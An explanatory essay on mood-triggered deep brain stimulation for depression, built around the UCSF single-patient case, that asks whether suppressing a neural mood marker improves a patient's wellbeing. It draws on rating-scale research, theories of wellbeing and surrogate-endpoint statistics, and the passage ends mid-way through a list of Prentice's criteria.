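# Brain implants that suppress a signal of low mood: does the person's life improve, or only the signal?

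## How a mood-triggered brain implant works

A mood-triggered brain implant records electrical activity inside the brain and delivers a short burst of current each time it detects a pattern associated with low mood. It combines two older technologies, the stimulating electrodes that surgeons implant for Parkinson's disease and the sensing implants that interrupt epileptic seizures. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) described the first published case, a woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

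### The illness, the electrodes and the scales

Doctors call depression treatment-resistant when two or more antidepressants, taken at proper doses for long enough, have not worked. About three in ten people with depression have this form, according to the trade news site Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). Implant trials recruit the most resistant of these patients. The UCSF trial requires a current episode of at least two years and four adequate treatments without lasting success, according to *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry. Psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthesia, must also have failed. Scangos and colleagues cite a one-year remission rate of about 3.5% for such patients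 under usual care.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends rapid electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, affecting a patch of tissue roughly half a centimetre to a centimetre across. In the ordinary, open-loop form, a doctor chooses the settings and the current runs continuously, whatever the patient's state. A closed-loop device records brain activity and starts or adjusts the current in response.

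That activity is the field potential, the summed voltage of many neurons near the electrode. Software separates it into frequency bands and measures the power (the strength of the fluctuation) in each. The UCSF team used six bands: delta (1–4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (5–8), alpha (9–12), beta (13–30), low gamma (31–70) and high gamma (71–150).

Researchers measure the severity of depression with rating scales. The Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS) is a ten-item clinician interview with a usual maximum score of 60. The 17-item Hamilton scale runs to 52, and a six-item version, the HAMD-6, keeps the symptoms that can change within a day. At UCSF those were sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy, and the patient scored them herself. The visual analogue scale is quicker still, since a person only marks how depressed or how anxious she feels on a line from 0 to 100. On all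 of these scales, a higher score is worse. Researchers usually count a fall of half or more as a response and a score near the bottom of the scale as remission. In the UCSF case, remission was a MADRS score below 10.

Ordinary DBS has a mixed record on these scales, which is much of the reason for developing closed-loop versions. Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018) review the controlled trials in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. RECLAIM, sponsored by the device maker Medtronic, targeted the ventral capsule and ventral striatum (VC/VS), a region of fibres and reward-related tissue deep in the front of the brain. Half the patients spent 16 weeks with the device off. When the investigators looked at the first 30 patients, MADRS scores had fallen by 8 points with stimulation and by 9.1 without it, and the trial stopped early. BROADEN, which targeted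 the subgenual cingulate cortex, also missed its primary endpoint. A European trial at the VC/VS had more success by treating patients openly first. Ten of its 25 patients responded over a year, and the investigators then switched devices off without telling patients when. Depression worsened in the patients who had responded but not in the others.

Many clinicians concluded from the two failures that DBS does little for depression. Widge and colleagues blame immature technology and trials that looked for the effect too early. They propose devices that steer a biomarker, a measurable feature of brain activity that tracks the illness, towards a healthy level. VC/VS stimulation often lifts mood within minutes, but the lift does not always last when stimulation is continuous. Scangos and colleagues hypothesize that short bursts, delivered only when symptoms are high, might produce the lift repeatedly.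 In their patient, they ultimately stimulated the region where RECLAIM had found no benefit, so the case for the new method depends on choosing both the site for each person and the time to stimulate it.

### Ten days of mapping

The patient was 36 and had lived with severe depression since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants had failed, as had ECT, and her MADRS score was 36. In October 2019 surgeons placed ten thin electrodes in both sides of her brain for ten days. The electrodes reached five regions: the VC/VS, the subgenual cingulate, the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, the hippocampus, and the amygdala, a small structure that is important in emotion.

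During that time the team ran two searches, one of them for a place where stimulation helped. The researchers tested pairs of electrode contacts at different strengths, then compared the promising ones with sham stimulation without her knowing which she was getting. Stimulating the right VC/VS worked best, and at one pair of contacts there her symptoms improved in 11 of 13 trials.

The other search was for neural activity that marked her bad periods. A statistical model can learn this only from mood ratings that vary, so the trial admits only people whose HAMD-6 score varies by at least two points over three days of repeated rating. In the laboratory, the patient also recalled events from her life, watched films and used social media to bring on changes in mood. She completed 335 scales in ten days. The team could use these data to learn which neural activity marked mood swings within hours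 or days, some of them provoked, but not whether the same activity separates a bad year from a good one.

Because single ratings are noisy, the researchers sorted her visual analogue scores for depression and anxiety into two groups instead of trying to predict each score. They used k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. They tuned the two clusters to match her HAMD-6 scores as closely as possible, and labelled one the "high symptom" state and the other the "low symptom" state. The prediction target was then a binary label based on her own reports of depression and anxiety, which left out anything else she might have said about her days.

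### From recordings to a decoder

About five times a day she rested for 15 minutes and then rated her symptoms. The team used only rest periods at least an hour away from any stimulation, which left 35 segments, each with a recording and a label. For each segment they computed power in the six bands. Averaging the power within each of ten brain areas (five on each side) gave 60 features, and keeping each contact separate gave 246.

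The decoder was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and converts the score into a probability of the high-symptom state by the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The penalty keeps the weights small to reduce overfitting when features far outnumber examples. Before fitting the model, the researchers selected the features whose power differed most between the two states relative to the variation within each. They trained on 80% of the segments, tested on the remaining 20%, and repeated this a thousand times with different splits. They also ran the whole procedure on shuffled labels to measure how well it would perform by chance.

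A decoder using only gamma power from the left and right amygdala identified the high- or low-symptom state correctly 77% of the time, with an area under the curve of 0.82. This means that if one high-symptom and one low-symptom segment are picked at random, the decoder gives the high-symptom one the higher score about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model built on regional averages did slightly worse, at 0.76.

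Each test uses only about seven segments, and all thousand splits draw on the same 35 segments from the same ten days. Repeating the split makes the average more stable but adds no data from other days. Looking for the signal again months later, with different hardware, was a more informative check.

The team also had other reasons to pair the amygdala with the VC/VS. Single test pulses in the VC/VS produced a stronger response in the amygdala than elsewhere in the mood network, and brain scans showed dense fibre tracts between the two. In a handful of trials, gamma power had also fallen when stimulation eased her symptoms. The team could therefore use the amygdala to detect a state that stimulating the VC/VS might change.

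### One rhythm, one threshold, six seconds

For the permanent implant, the team used the NeuroPace RNS System, which US regulators had approved for epilepsy. A review of the field, *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*, reports a median fall in seizures of around 75% by the ninth year of the main long-term study of responsive stimulation for epilepsy. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the depression device, because a seizure is itself abnormal electrical activity that the implant can detect, whereas with low mood it can detect only activity that tends to accompany the mood.

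Surgeons placed two leads, each with four contacts, on the right side only. One lead sensed activity in the amygdala, and the other stimulated the VC/VS. The NeuroPace device tracks power in only a few frequency bands over a few seconds, so it could not run the decoder that had found the marker and used a simpler rule based on one rhythm. With no lead on the left, it also could not record that half of the bilateral signal.

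The marker still tracked the patient's mood during ordinary activities, including social media and an online therapy session, while a wand held near her head streamed ten-minute recordings from the implant. Over 16 ratings, amygdala gamma power correlated with self-rated depression at r² = 0.79, meaning that a straight-line fit accounts for 79% of the variation in her scores. The r² was 0.68 for the HAMD-6 and 0.53 for self-rated anxiety. These values are high for psychiatry, but they come from 16 points in one person, and they describe the link before the device began to alter the signal.

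For two and a half months, the implant only recorded while the team adjusted the detection rule. In the final version, each cycle of the loop worked as follows.

1. The device follows activity between about 29 and 125 hertz at two pairs of contacts in the right amygdala, in a sliding window of two seconds.
2. If the activity at either pair crosses 0.8% of the device's full amplitude scale, the device registers a detection.
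3. It then delivers six seconds of stimulation to the right VC/VS, at 100 pulses a second and a current of 1 milliampere.
4. Sensing resumes, and the next crossing starts another burst.

The mood signal in this loop is thus a count of threshold crossings. The team collected 18 more recordings to test how well the count tracked her symptoms. The count predicted her high or low symptom state with 87% accuracy, and it correlated with self-rated depression (r² = 0.59) and with the HAMD-6 (r² = 0.65). The 0.59 is lower than the 0.79 for gamma power itself, which suggests that reducing a continuous measure to a count loses some information, but the samples are too small to estimate how much.

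The team also compared her daily ratings with the daily count over two months, using a method that allows one series to shift by a few days relative to the other. The ratings matched the actual count more closely than they matched shuffled versions of it (p = 0.00028). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Shuffling the days removes any slow drift, so two series could pass the test merely by drifting in the same direction.

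The researchers tried bursts of 6, 12, 18 and 36 seconds, holding the total dose constant, to find stimulation that worked over a quarter of an hour without the patient noticing each burst begin. Six-second bursts at 1 milliampere met both aims. At 2 milliamperes, or through other contacts, she could feel the current, and on some trials her response was worse. In daily use, the device detected the signal several hundred times a day, and the team capped the number of bursts because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep.

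### Her outcome, and what it can support

The team switched stimulation on at day 74. By the next morning her HAMD-6 score had fallen from 12 to 1, and her self-rated depression from 77 to 23. Her MADRS score fell from 33 before stimulation to 14 after 12 days of it, and several months later dropped below 10, which counts as remission. The improvement lasted up to the time of writing.

Some other explanations for her improvement look weak. Depression this persistent rarely lifts on its own, and even more rarely overnight. Surgery alone can improve mood for a while. Widge and colleagues describe a small trial in which two of four patients met the criterion for response after a month with electrodes in place but no current. But her electrodes had been in place for more than two months, and her score was still 33. Expectation is harder to rule out. Scangos and colleagues report no period of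 closed-loop therapy with the current secretly off, so nobody can say how much of the change came from her knowing that treatment had begun.

The researchers acknowledge the study's limitations. They had one patient. She did not know where or how strongly they were stimulating, but the clinicians were "usually but not always blinded". Sensations unrelated to mood may have affected her answers. The marker might change over time, and other patients might have a different one or none. They call the study a proof of concept and say that testing efficacy would require a randomised, double-blind trial with enough participants.

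She was part of a trial that could supply some of the missing comparison. It plans for 12 patients, who each go through three six-week periods in random order: stimulation triggered by the biomarker, no stimulation, and stimulation triggered by a sham biomarker. After six months of treatment they go through all three again. If patients do equally well in the sham-biomarker period, when the bursts have nothing to do with their gamma power, then the benefit comes from stimulating the right place, and reading mood from the brain adds little. The registry copy shows the trial as still enrolling, but that may be out of date, since DataLookout, a site that tracks changes to registry entries, dates the latest amendment to April 2023.

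### Devices in late 2026

Few of the implants now in trials for depression both sense brain activity and respond to it. The UCSF device does, as does DeepAxtiv, which a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou announced on 24 November 2026. DeepAxtiv converts brain activity into indicators of symptoms and uses them to adjust its settings. Inside BCI reports results from six patients, with no control group or published paper, and plans for registration trials in 2027. At Baylor College of Medicine, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, researchers recorded mood-related activity in three patients for nine days through temporary electrodes. They used the recordings to set up the stimulation, not to adjust it continuously. Abbott's TRANSCEND study, the larger American effort, tests stimulation without sensing. All of its roughly 100 participants have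 implants, and half have the current on. US regulators have still not approved deep brain stimulation for depression, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026). Motif Neurotech, a Houston company often mentioned in the press alongside brain-reading firms, won permission in April 2026 for its first trial, which tests a blueberry-sized stimulator that sits in the skull above the brain's outer membrane. The trial's main goal is to show safety over 12 months, and the company describes the monitoring of brain signals as still in development.

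### From a life to a signal

Motif's chief executive, Jacob Robinson, wants that monitoring because in psychiatry "we don't have an objective measure of a patient's well being", as he said in *A Brain Implant for Depression Is About to Be Tested in Humans*, WIRED's report on the trial. He compared this to managing diabetes by how one feels. But a mood implant measures a brain signal that is only indirectly related to what the patient wants to regain, whereas a glucose meter measures the substance that treatment has to control.

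A person's wellbeing is how well her life is going for her, including her work, companionship, plans and losses. Mood is a part of wellbeing, or a sign of it. A rating scale turns mood and a few other symptoms into a score, and a decoder or a threshold turns brain activity into an estimate of that score. The device receives only the estimate, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the score, as the score is for mood and mood is for wellbeing. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

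For a woman who has had severe depression for decades, low mood may well be most of what keeps her from a life she would call good. If so, a device that relieves it hundreds of times a day could be very close to what she needs. But the number of gamma bursts could also fall without any change in her depression rating, or the rating could fall without her life improving.

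## What a low-mood score leaves out of a person's life

The UCSF decoder learned from labels that reflected only how depressed and anxious the patient felt. Suppose she felt equally depressed and anxious on two afternoons, but had company on one and was lonely on the other. Both afternoons get the same label, so training treats any difference between the two recordings as noise. Loneliness can affect the mood signal only to the extent that it changes her ratings of depression or anxiety.

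Some of these omissions are unavoidable, because marriages and careers hardly change during ten days of mapping. Much of what matters to a person over years is therefore excluded before the recording starts.

### What the scales count

Full clinical scales cover more symptoms than the HAMD-6, but the symptoms vary from scale to scale. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression*, Fried (2017) compared seven common scales, including the Hamilton scale and the MADRS, and sorted their items into 52 distinct symptoms. He measured the overlap between each pair of scales with the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two scales with 20 symptoms each, 10 of them shared, would score 10/30, or 0.33. The average across all pairs was 0.36. Two in five symptoms appeared in a single scale, and only 12% appeared in all seven.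 Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, lists these as sad mood, fatigue, reduced appetite and three kinds of insomnia.

The measured overlap depends on how finely the symptoms are divided, because broad groups make scales look more alike. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* adapted Fried's method, using a language model to sort the items, and found a mean overlap of 0.574 among adult depression questionnaires. The model grouped the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory into 12 symptoms. Even with groups this broad, the overlap was far from complete. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) notes that total scores from different scales often correlate only moderately, and advises researchers to use several scales at once. Two teams could therefore each train a decoder to detect "depression" and build devices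 that respond to different things.

Who does the scoring also matters. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales* analysed ratings of 1,014 depressed inpatients and concluded that self-ratings may reflect a distinct dimension of the illness, so self-ratings and clinician ratings complement each other. The UCSF team trained the decoder on self-ratings but judged remission by the MADRS, a clinician interview. This is a mild safeguard, because the team did not judge the device solely by the scores used to train it.

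A more direct test of the scales is whether they cover what patients care about. *Heterogeneity of outcome measures in depression trials* (Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 80 concerns from an earlier survey, which had drawn them from the free-text answers of 1,912 people with depression, 624 clinicians and 464 informal carers in 52 countries. Sixty-four of the concerns are symptoms, and the other 16 are about functioning, such as sick leave or difficulties in parenting. People who had lived with depression matched the items of self-report scales to these concerns, and clinicians did the same for the clinician-scored scales.

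| Scale | Scored by | Symptoms covered (of 64) | Functioning covered (of 16) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, 21-item version | Clinician | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| MADRS | Clinician | 41 | 1 | 42 |
| Beck Depression Inventory-II | Patient | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Patient Health Questionnaire-9 | Patient | 21 | 1 | 22 |

These counts are generous because the raters could match one item to several concerns. They matched the MADRS item on inner tension to anxiety, irritability and restlessness. The ten MADRS items cover 42 concerns, more than four per item on average, so a one-point fall on an item does not show which concern has improved. The functioning column is more worrying, because a patient could reach remission on the MADRS, the scale that UCSF used, with almost no evidence in her score about whether she can work, parent or see friends.

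Seven concerns appeared in none of the 25 most-used measures. They included being able to get out of bed, regulating one's emotions, and mental pain, which was the third most common concern in the original survey. When clinicians matched the concerns to the scales, they found that none of the nine leading clinician scales covered emotional blunting or feeling alone. The omission of blunting matters for an implant because a device that dulled all feeling could reduce sadness, and the dulling would not worsen the score. Veal and colleagues caution that the survey aimed for range and did not rank the concerns, so the missing ones may matter less to patients than those the scales include.

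### What patients count as recovery

Zimmerman, McGlinchey and colleagues (2006), in *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined*, asked 535 outpatients in Rhode Island to rate 16 possible signs of remission. The patients most often gave the top rating to features of positive mental health such as optimism and self-confidence, followed by a return to their usual selves and to their usual level of functioning. Absence of symptoms came close behind. On average, each patient called 10.7 of the 16 signs very important, so they were asking for both functioning and relief more than ranking one above the other.

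Patients' own judgments of whether they are in remission can also differ from their scores. *Discordance Between Researchers and Patients in Defining Remission From Depression* (Zimmerman, 2012) summarises a later study of 245 outpatients, in which about half of those whose Hamilton scores put them in remission did not think they were. Those who agreed that they were in remission also had fewer symptoms left, so part of the disagreement comes from where the cutoff is set and not from what the scale leaves out. In a separate analysis of patients who scored just above the cutoff, a quarter considered themselves in remission, and they had better functioning and greater life satisfaction than the rest.

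*Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression* suggests the same on a much smaller scale, based on focus groups with 11 patients and interviews with seven clinicians. Both groups brought up social functioning, relationships, quality of life and personal goals. Every clinician stressed symptom reduction, which was not an obvious theme among the patients.

Most of this evidence comes from people less ill than those who receive implants. The Rhode Island patients were in ordinary outpatient care, and most had medical insurance. Someone in the third year of an unbroken episode, after ECT has failed, might well rank an end to the pain above optimism.

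### Four theories and one device

Whether the omissions matter depends on what makes a life go well. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) separates intrinsic goods, which make a life better in themselves, from instrumental goods such as wealth, which are valuable only as means. Theories of wellbeing disagree about which goods are intrinsic. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts the theories into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective list views. Social scientists often use another theory, life satisfaction. These theories differ on how much a device improves its user's life if it reduces her misery but changes nothing else, leaving her with the same job, or none, and the same few friends.

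Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured each experience by its intensity and duration. By that measure, a device that removes an intense pain lasting decades does enormous good. But depression scales stop at zero, which means no symptoms, and don't measure joy. A patient who feels little pleasure or pain all day could have an excellent score and a hedonic balance near zero.

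Pleasures also seem to have no single feeling in common, as Parfit points out. Some hedonists therefore count an experience as good to the extent that the person prefers it for how it feels. Parfit's example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. On this view, a patient who dislikes her new calm has gained less than her score suggests.

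On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Anyone who volunteers for brain surgery wants relief badly, so the device fulfils one of her strongest desires, but it doesn't fulfil her wish to work or to have a family. Depression also reduces wanting as well as enjoyment. Someone who has stopped wanting friends has no frustrated desire for them, so a theory that simply adds up present desires would rate an isolated but comfortable life rather highly. Parfit imagines being addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure but that you crave every morning and can always get. Adding up fulfilled desires implies that the addiction improves your life, which few people would accept. He thinks it more plausible to count desires about one's life as a whole. On that view, we should ask which life the implant patient would choose, and relief is one part of the answer.

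Life satisfaction theories judge how well a person's life is going by her own verdict on it. Mood colours such verdicts, so the device could raise her satisfaction while her circumstances stay the same. It is hard to tell whether this would make her verdict more accurate or less. A severely depressed woman who judges her life worthless is probably mistaken, and relief may let her see it accurately, but it might also make her content with things she has good reason to change. L. W. Sumner, who defends a theory of this type in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), requires the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous, but we cannot tell from a satisfaction questionnaire whether it is.

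Objective list theories count some things as good for us whether or not we want them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent. On a simple version of these theories, the device removes one bad thing and adds no good ones. Parfit was drawn to a combined view, on which what is good for someone is to take part in worthwhile activities and also to want or enjoy them. On this view, the device can do much more good. A depressed mother who feels nothing when she plays with her children is already doing something worthwhile, and relief could let her enjoy it with no change in her circumstances.

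### The experience machine and the bereaved patient

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank while scientists used electrodes to stimulate her brain, so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them, and want contact with the real world. If they are right to refuse, hedonism is false, since the machine offers the best possible balance of pleasure over pain. A desire theorist can easily explain the refusal, because the woman in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one.

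The refusal may partly reflect people's attachment to the lives they already have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students that they were already living in such a machine and asked whether they would like to leave, close to half chose to stay.

A mood implant uses electrodes, as Nozick's experience machine does, but otherwise has little in common with it. Its user keeps true beliefs and real friends, and she can actually write the novel that the machine would only make her feel she was writing. Severe depression cuts people off from the world more than six seconds of current does, so a working implant would usually put them in closer contact with reality. Nozick's worry still applies to a device that keeps someone calm whatever happens, because people register what happens to them partly through their feelings, and the device would take some of that away.

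If the husband of a patient in remission died, her grief might raise amygdala activity much as her depression did, and the implant could respond with several hundred bursts a day. This case is hypothetical, but nothing in the UCSF training data would prevent it. The team provoked some of its own patient's mood changes by asking her to recall events from her life, and it did not label sadness with a cause separately from sadness without one.

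A hedonist would approve of the suppression, as long as it did not cause her more pain or less pleasure later. But the patient may want to grieve, and may regard the sorrow as part of having loved him. If she does, the device fails her on a desire theory even though it works as designed. An objective list theorist could say that it has weakened her response to something true and important.

A doctor might reply that bereavement can set off a depression like any other. Partly for that reason, the American Psychiatric Association in 2013 dropped the rule in its diagnostic manual against diagnosing depression in the first two months after a death unless the signs were severe. In a woman with decades of illness, the same bursts might be preventing a relapse. In the first week, her psychiatrist could not be sure whether they were doing that or suppressing grief, and the implant could not distinguish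 the two.

In *Is Depression an Adaptation?* (2000), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, Fried's co-author, suggests that ordinary low mood evolved to hold people back when effort would be dangerous or wasted, especially when they persist with a goal they cannot reach. In his account, pessimism and lack of energy save resources and eventually push the person to try something else. If Nesse is right, a device that cancels low mood could make a hopeless job or a bad marriage comfortable enough that the person stays in it.

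Nesse's theory also contains a strong argument for treatment. He compares defences such as pain and anxiety to a smoke detector. A false alarm does little harm and a missed fire may be disastrous, so natural selection makes these defences too easy to trigger. Most defensive responses are therefore unnecessary, and doctors can usually block them safely, as they do with painkillers. Low mood that has lasted since childhood is a poor guide to whether any particular goal is worth pursuing. Natural selection also favours whatever helps people leave descendants, which need not be good for the people themselves. Evolutionary accounts of this kind are also hard to test. At most, Nesse's gives a clinician reason to ask what a patient's low mood might be responding to before suppressing it.

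### What relief is worth

For the people now in these trials, relief would be a very large gain on any of the four theories. Before the implant, the UCSF patient had unremitting suicidal impulses (Freeman 2021, *Personalized brain stimulation could treat untreatable depression*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wellbeing can be negative, so that someone in terrible and permanent agony has a life worse for her than no life at all. A device that brings a person from there to neutral helps her more than most treatments help anyone. It also fulfills what may be her strongest desire and relieves something that any plausible objective list would count as a serious evil. Some philosophers think a life that begins badly and improves is better than one with the same total wellbeing that declines. On that view, recovery at 36 has a value beyond the relief of each day.

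The assumption that the device changes nothing else is also unrealistic for these patients, because relief is good in itself and also makes other improvements possible. Depression takes away the energy and concentration that a person needs to work, look after friendships or benefit from psychotherapy. Freeman reports the researchers' view that cognitive behavioural therapy is almost impossible during severe depression, and the patient's account was similar. Once stimulation began, she said, she was "finally able to use the therapy skills" that she had learned earlier. It is unreasonable to fault an implant for not supplying a job or a marriage right away, since its user may need years to build them.

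This is the best argument for the devices, but it depends on how severe the depression is and on whether the patient uses her new capacity. The worse the misery, the larger the share of a person's lost wellbeing that relief restores, so the argument weakens as companies turn to milder depression. Relief may be necessary for the other goods without being enough for them, especially after fifteen years out of work. Trials can measure how often those goods follow.

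### What studies have measured beyond symptoms

Few depression trials use daily functioning or quality of life as a primary outcome. Veal and colleagues reviewed 450 trials, of which 156 used the Hamilton scale as a primary outcome. One used the Sheehan Disability Scale, which measures how much symptoms disrupt work, social life and family life. One used the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, and three used the World Health Organization's short quality-of-life questionnaire.

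The most relevant deep brain stimulation result comes from a Shanghai study of 26 patients with refractory depression, described in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026). The patients received stimulation of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the nucleus accumbens, two neighbouring structures deep in the front of the brain. During the open-label phase, when everyone knew that the current was on, depression, anxiety, quality of life and disability all improved. The last two improvements suggest that relief also helped the rest of the patients' lives.

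The result is encouraging but has some weaknesses. *Closing the loop in psychiatric deep brain stimulation* (2024) reports that psychiatric DBS has often done well in open-label trials and then had less success in randomised ones, and hope can raise patients' ratings of their quality of life as easily as their ratings of mood. Quality-of-life questionnaires also tend to ask about mood, sleep and energy, so they partly measure depression a second time. Even when average mood and average quality of life both improve, some patients may have improved on only one. Counts of days worked or friends seen would be harder to inflate.

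Studies of Parkinson's disease suggest that standard measures can miss benefits as well as failures. Fleeting and colleagues describe a study of eight patients who switched from continuous stimulation to a closed-loop version that follows the beta rhythm, a marker of their movement problems. In short questionnaires answered during daily life, the patients reported significantly better overall wellbeing but only a trend towards better general movement. Six of the eight kept the closed-loop setting. In another study, Parkinson's patients said that stimulation had restored personal characteristics they valued, which the usual outcome scales do not adequately capture. An implant can evidently help patients in ways that its target signal does not measure, at least in an illness where the marker is well understood.

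Depressed patients and their families give more mixed accounts in interviews. For *"Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain"* (2021), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients and five carers before implantation and again nine months after stimulation began. The patients had chosen surgery because life with severe depression was intolerable and they had run out of other treatments. Afterwards, they and their carers compared life with the device to a roller coaster, with good moods that did not last. Many had not expected finding the right settings to take so long. A rating at a single follow-up visit would record the patient's mood at only one point in these ups and downs. The carers also describe the patient's daily life from the outside, which a self-rating cannot do.

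The UCSF patient, whom Freeman identifies only as Sarah, gave a much brighter account a year into her treatment. She said her life took "an immediate upward turn" when the team switched on the permanent device, and that she had since been able to return to her best self and "rebuild a life worth living". The Rhode Island patients had put a return to their usual self near the top of their list, just behind positive mental health. On a life satisfaction theory, Sarah's verdict is close to what matters. But she is only one person, and she was speaking at a press briefing about the study. A patient in a later trial became more anxious while the signal indicated good mood.

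### What two good correlations guarantee

Even if the signal correlates well with the mood rating, and the rating correlates reasonably well with wellbeing, the signal may not be correlated with wellbeing at all, so developers can't rely on those two correlations to connect them. For example, if the first correlation is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, with each measure scored so that higher is better, the correlation between the signal and wellbeing could still be zero. Both figures are illustrative. The first is close to the UCSF result, where an r² of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, but the second is made up.

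Multiplying the two gives 0.48, which would be the right answer if the signal carried no information about wellbeing beyond what the rating already contains. Nobody has shown that this is true of any mood implant. Without that assumption, correlations of a and b allow the third to lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the square root is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the correlation between the signal and wellbeing can be anything from 0 to 0.96.

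The range can be seen by picturing each measure as an arrow, with the correlation between two measures equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.6 is about 53 degrees. The signal and wellbeing are therefore 90 degrees apart if their arrows lie on opposite sides of the rating's arrow, which gives a correlation of 0, and about 16 degrees apart if they lie on the same side, which gives a correlation of 0.96.

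The signal can have zero correlation with wellbeing even in a simple case. Suppose a mood rating equals 0.8 × calm + 0.6 × hope, where calm and hope are uncorrelated and measured in standard units. The signal tracks calm perfectly, but the patient's wellbeing depends entirely on hope. The signal then correlates with the rating at 0.8 and the rating correlates with wellbeing at 0.6, but the signal has no correlation with wellbeing. A device could calm her and improve her rating while leaving her life as it was. If her wellbeing instead depended almost entirely on calm, the signal would track it better than the questionnaire used to train it.

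When the first two correlations are stronger, the third has a narrower possible range. If a and b are the first two, the third must be positive whenever a² + b² is greater than 1. In the example, that sum is exactly 1. Raising the second correlation to 0.7 lifts the third's minimum only to about 0.13. With the first two both at 0.9, the minimum is 0.62, but psychiatric measures rarely agree that closely.

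Even this calculation is valid only if all three measures come from the same people over the same period. The UCSF correlations compare one woman's better and worse hours, whereas studies that relate depression scores to quality of life usually compare many people with one another. The two kinds of correlation cannot be combined, because a measure that separates happy people from unhappy ones may be a poor guide to how one person's happiness changes from day to day. To find out where in the range a particular implant falls, its developers would have to measure wellbeing directly, in the same patients and over the same months as the signal.

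## How a marker can improve while the patient does not

The UCSF team measured how closely amygdala gamma power tracked mood before the implant began treating the patient. The correlations therefore reflect how she felt when her gamma power was low without treatment. Once treatment starts, the current itself can lower gamma power, and her mood may not be the same when it does.

A thermometer can show that a child has a fever, but cooling the thermometer won't cure the fever. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, has a notation for this difference. P(mood | signal = low) is the probability of a given mood when we observe a low signal, and P(mood | do(signal = low)) is its probability when we force the signal low. A correlation describes only the first probability, which can be very different from the second.

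### Four possible links between the signal and mood

If gamma activity in the amygdala helps to produce low mood, stimulation that lowers gamma improves the patient's mood. The improvement may still be modest if gamma is only one of several causes. If excess gamma accounts for a third of her low mood, a device that removes all of it leaves the other two thirds.

Gamma might instead be a by-product of low mood, as a hoarse voice is of a cold. A device that only lowered gamma would then leave her as depressed as before. But if stimulation relieves her low mood by acting elsewhere in the brain, gamma falls because she feels better, and it is a good guide to her progress without influencing it.

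Gamma and mood may also share a cause without affecting each other. Several nights of bad sleep, for example, might raise her gamma power and lower her mood, so that the two changed together. In that case, lowering gamma would not help her, but better sleep would both lower gamma and improve her mood.

Finally, if gamma is not itself a cause of low mood, stimulation might lower gamma without affecting mood. Current in the VC/VS could act on the amygdala through the dense fibre tracts that connect the two sites, and suppress gamma there directly. The device would then detect fewer threshold crossings, but the patient would feel the same. If gamma does cause low mood, these same tracts may be how the treatment works.

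In the published case, the patient's gamma power fell as her symptoms eased during a handful of test stimulations. We would expect this if gamma caused her low mood, if gamma resulted from it, or if the current changed the two separately, so we cannot tell from this case which is true.

### Prentice's criteria

Drug researchers have faced the same problem for decades with surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory measurements or physical signs that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Surrogates make trials faster and cheaper. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) describe a trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer, which might need more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths, but only about a third as many if it counted cancers found by biopsy.

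Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for using such a marker. A test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four requirements:

1. The treatment changes the marker.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The marker predicts the true outcome.
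4. Once we know the marker, knowing which treatment a patient had tells us nothing more about the outcome.

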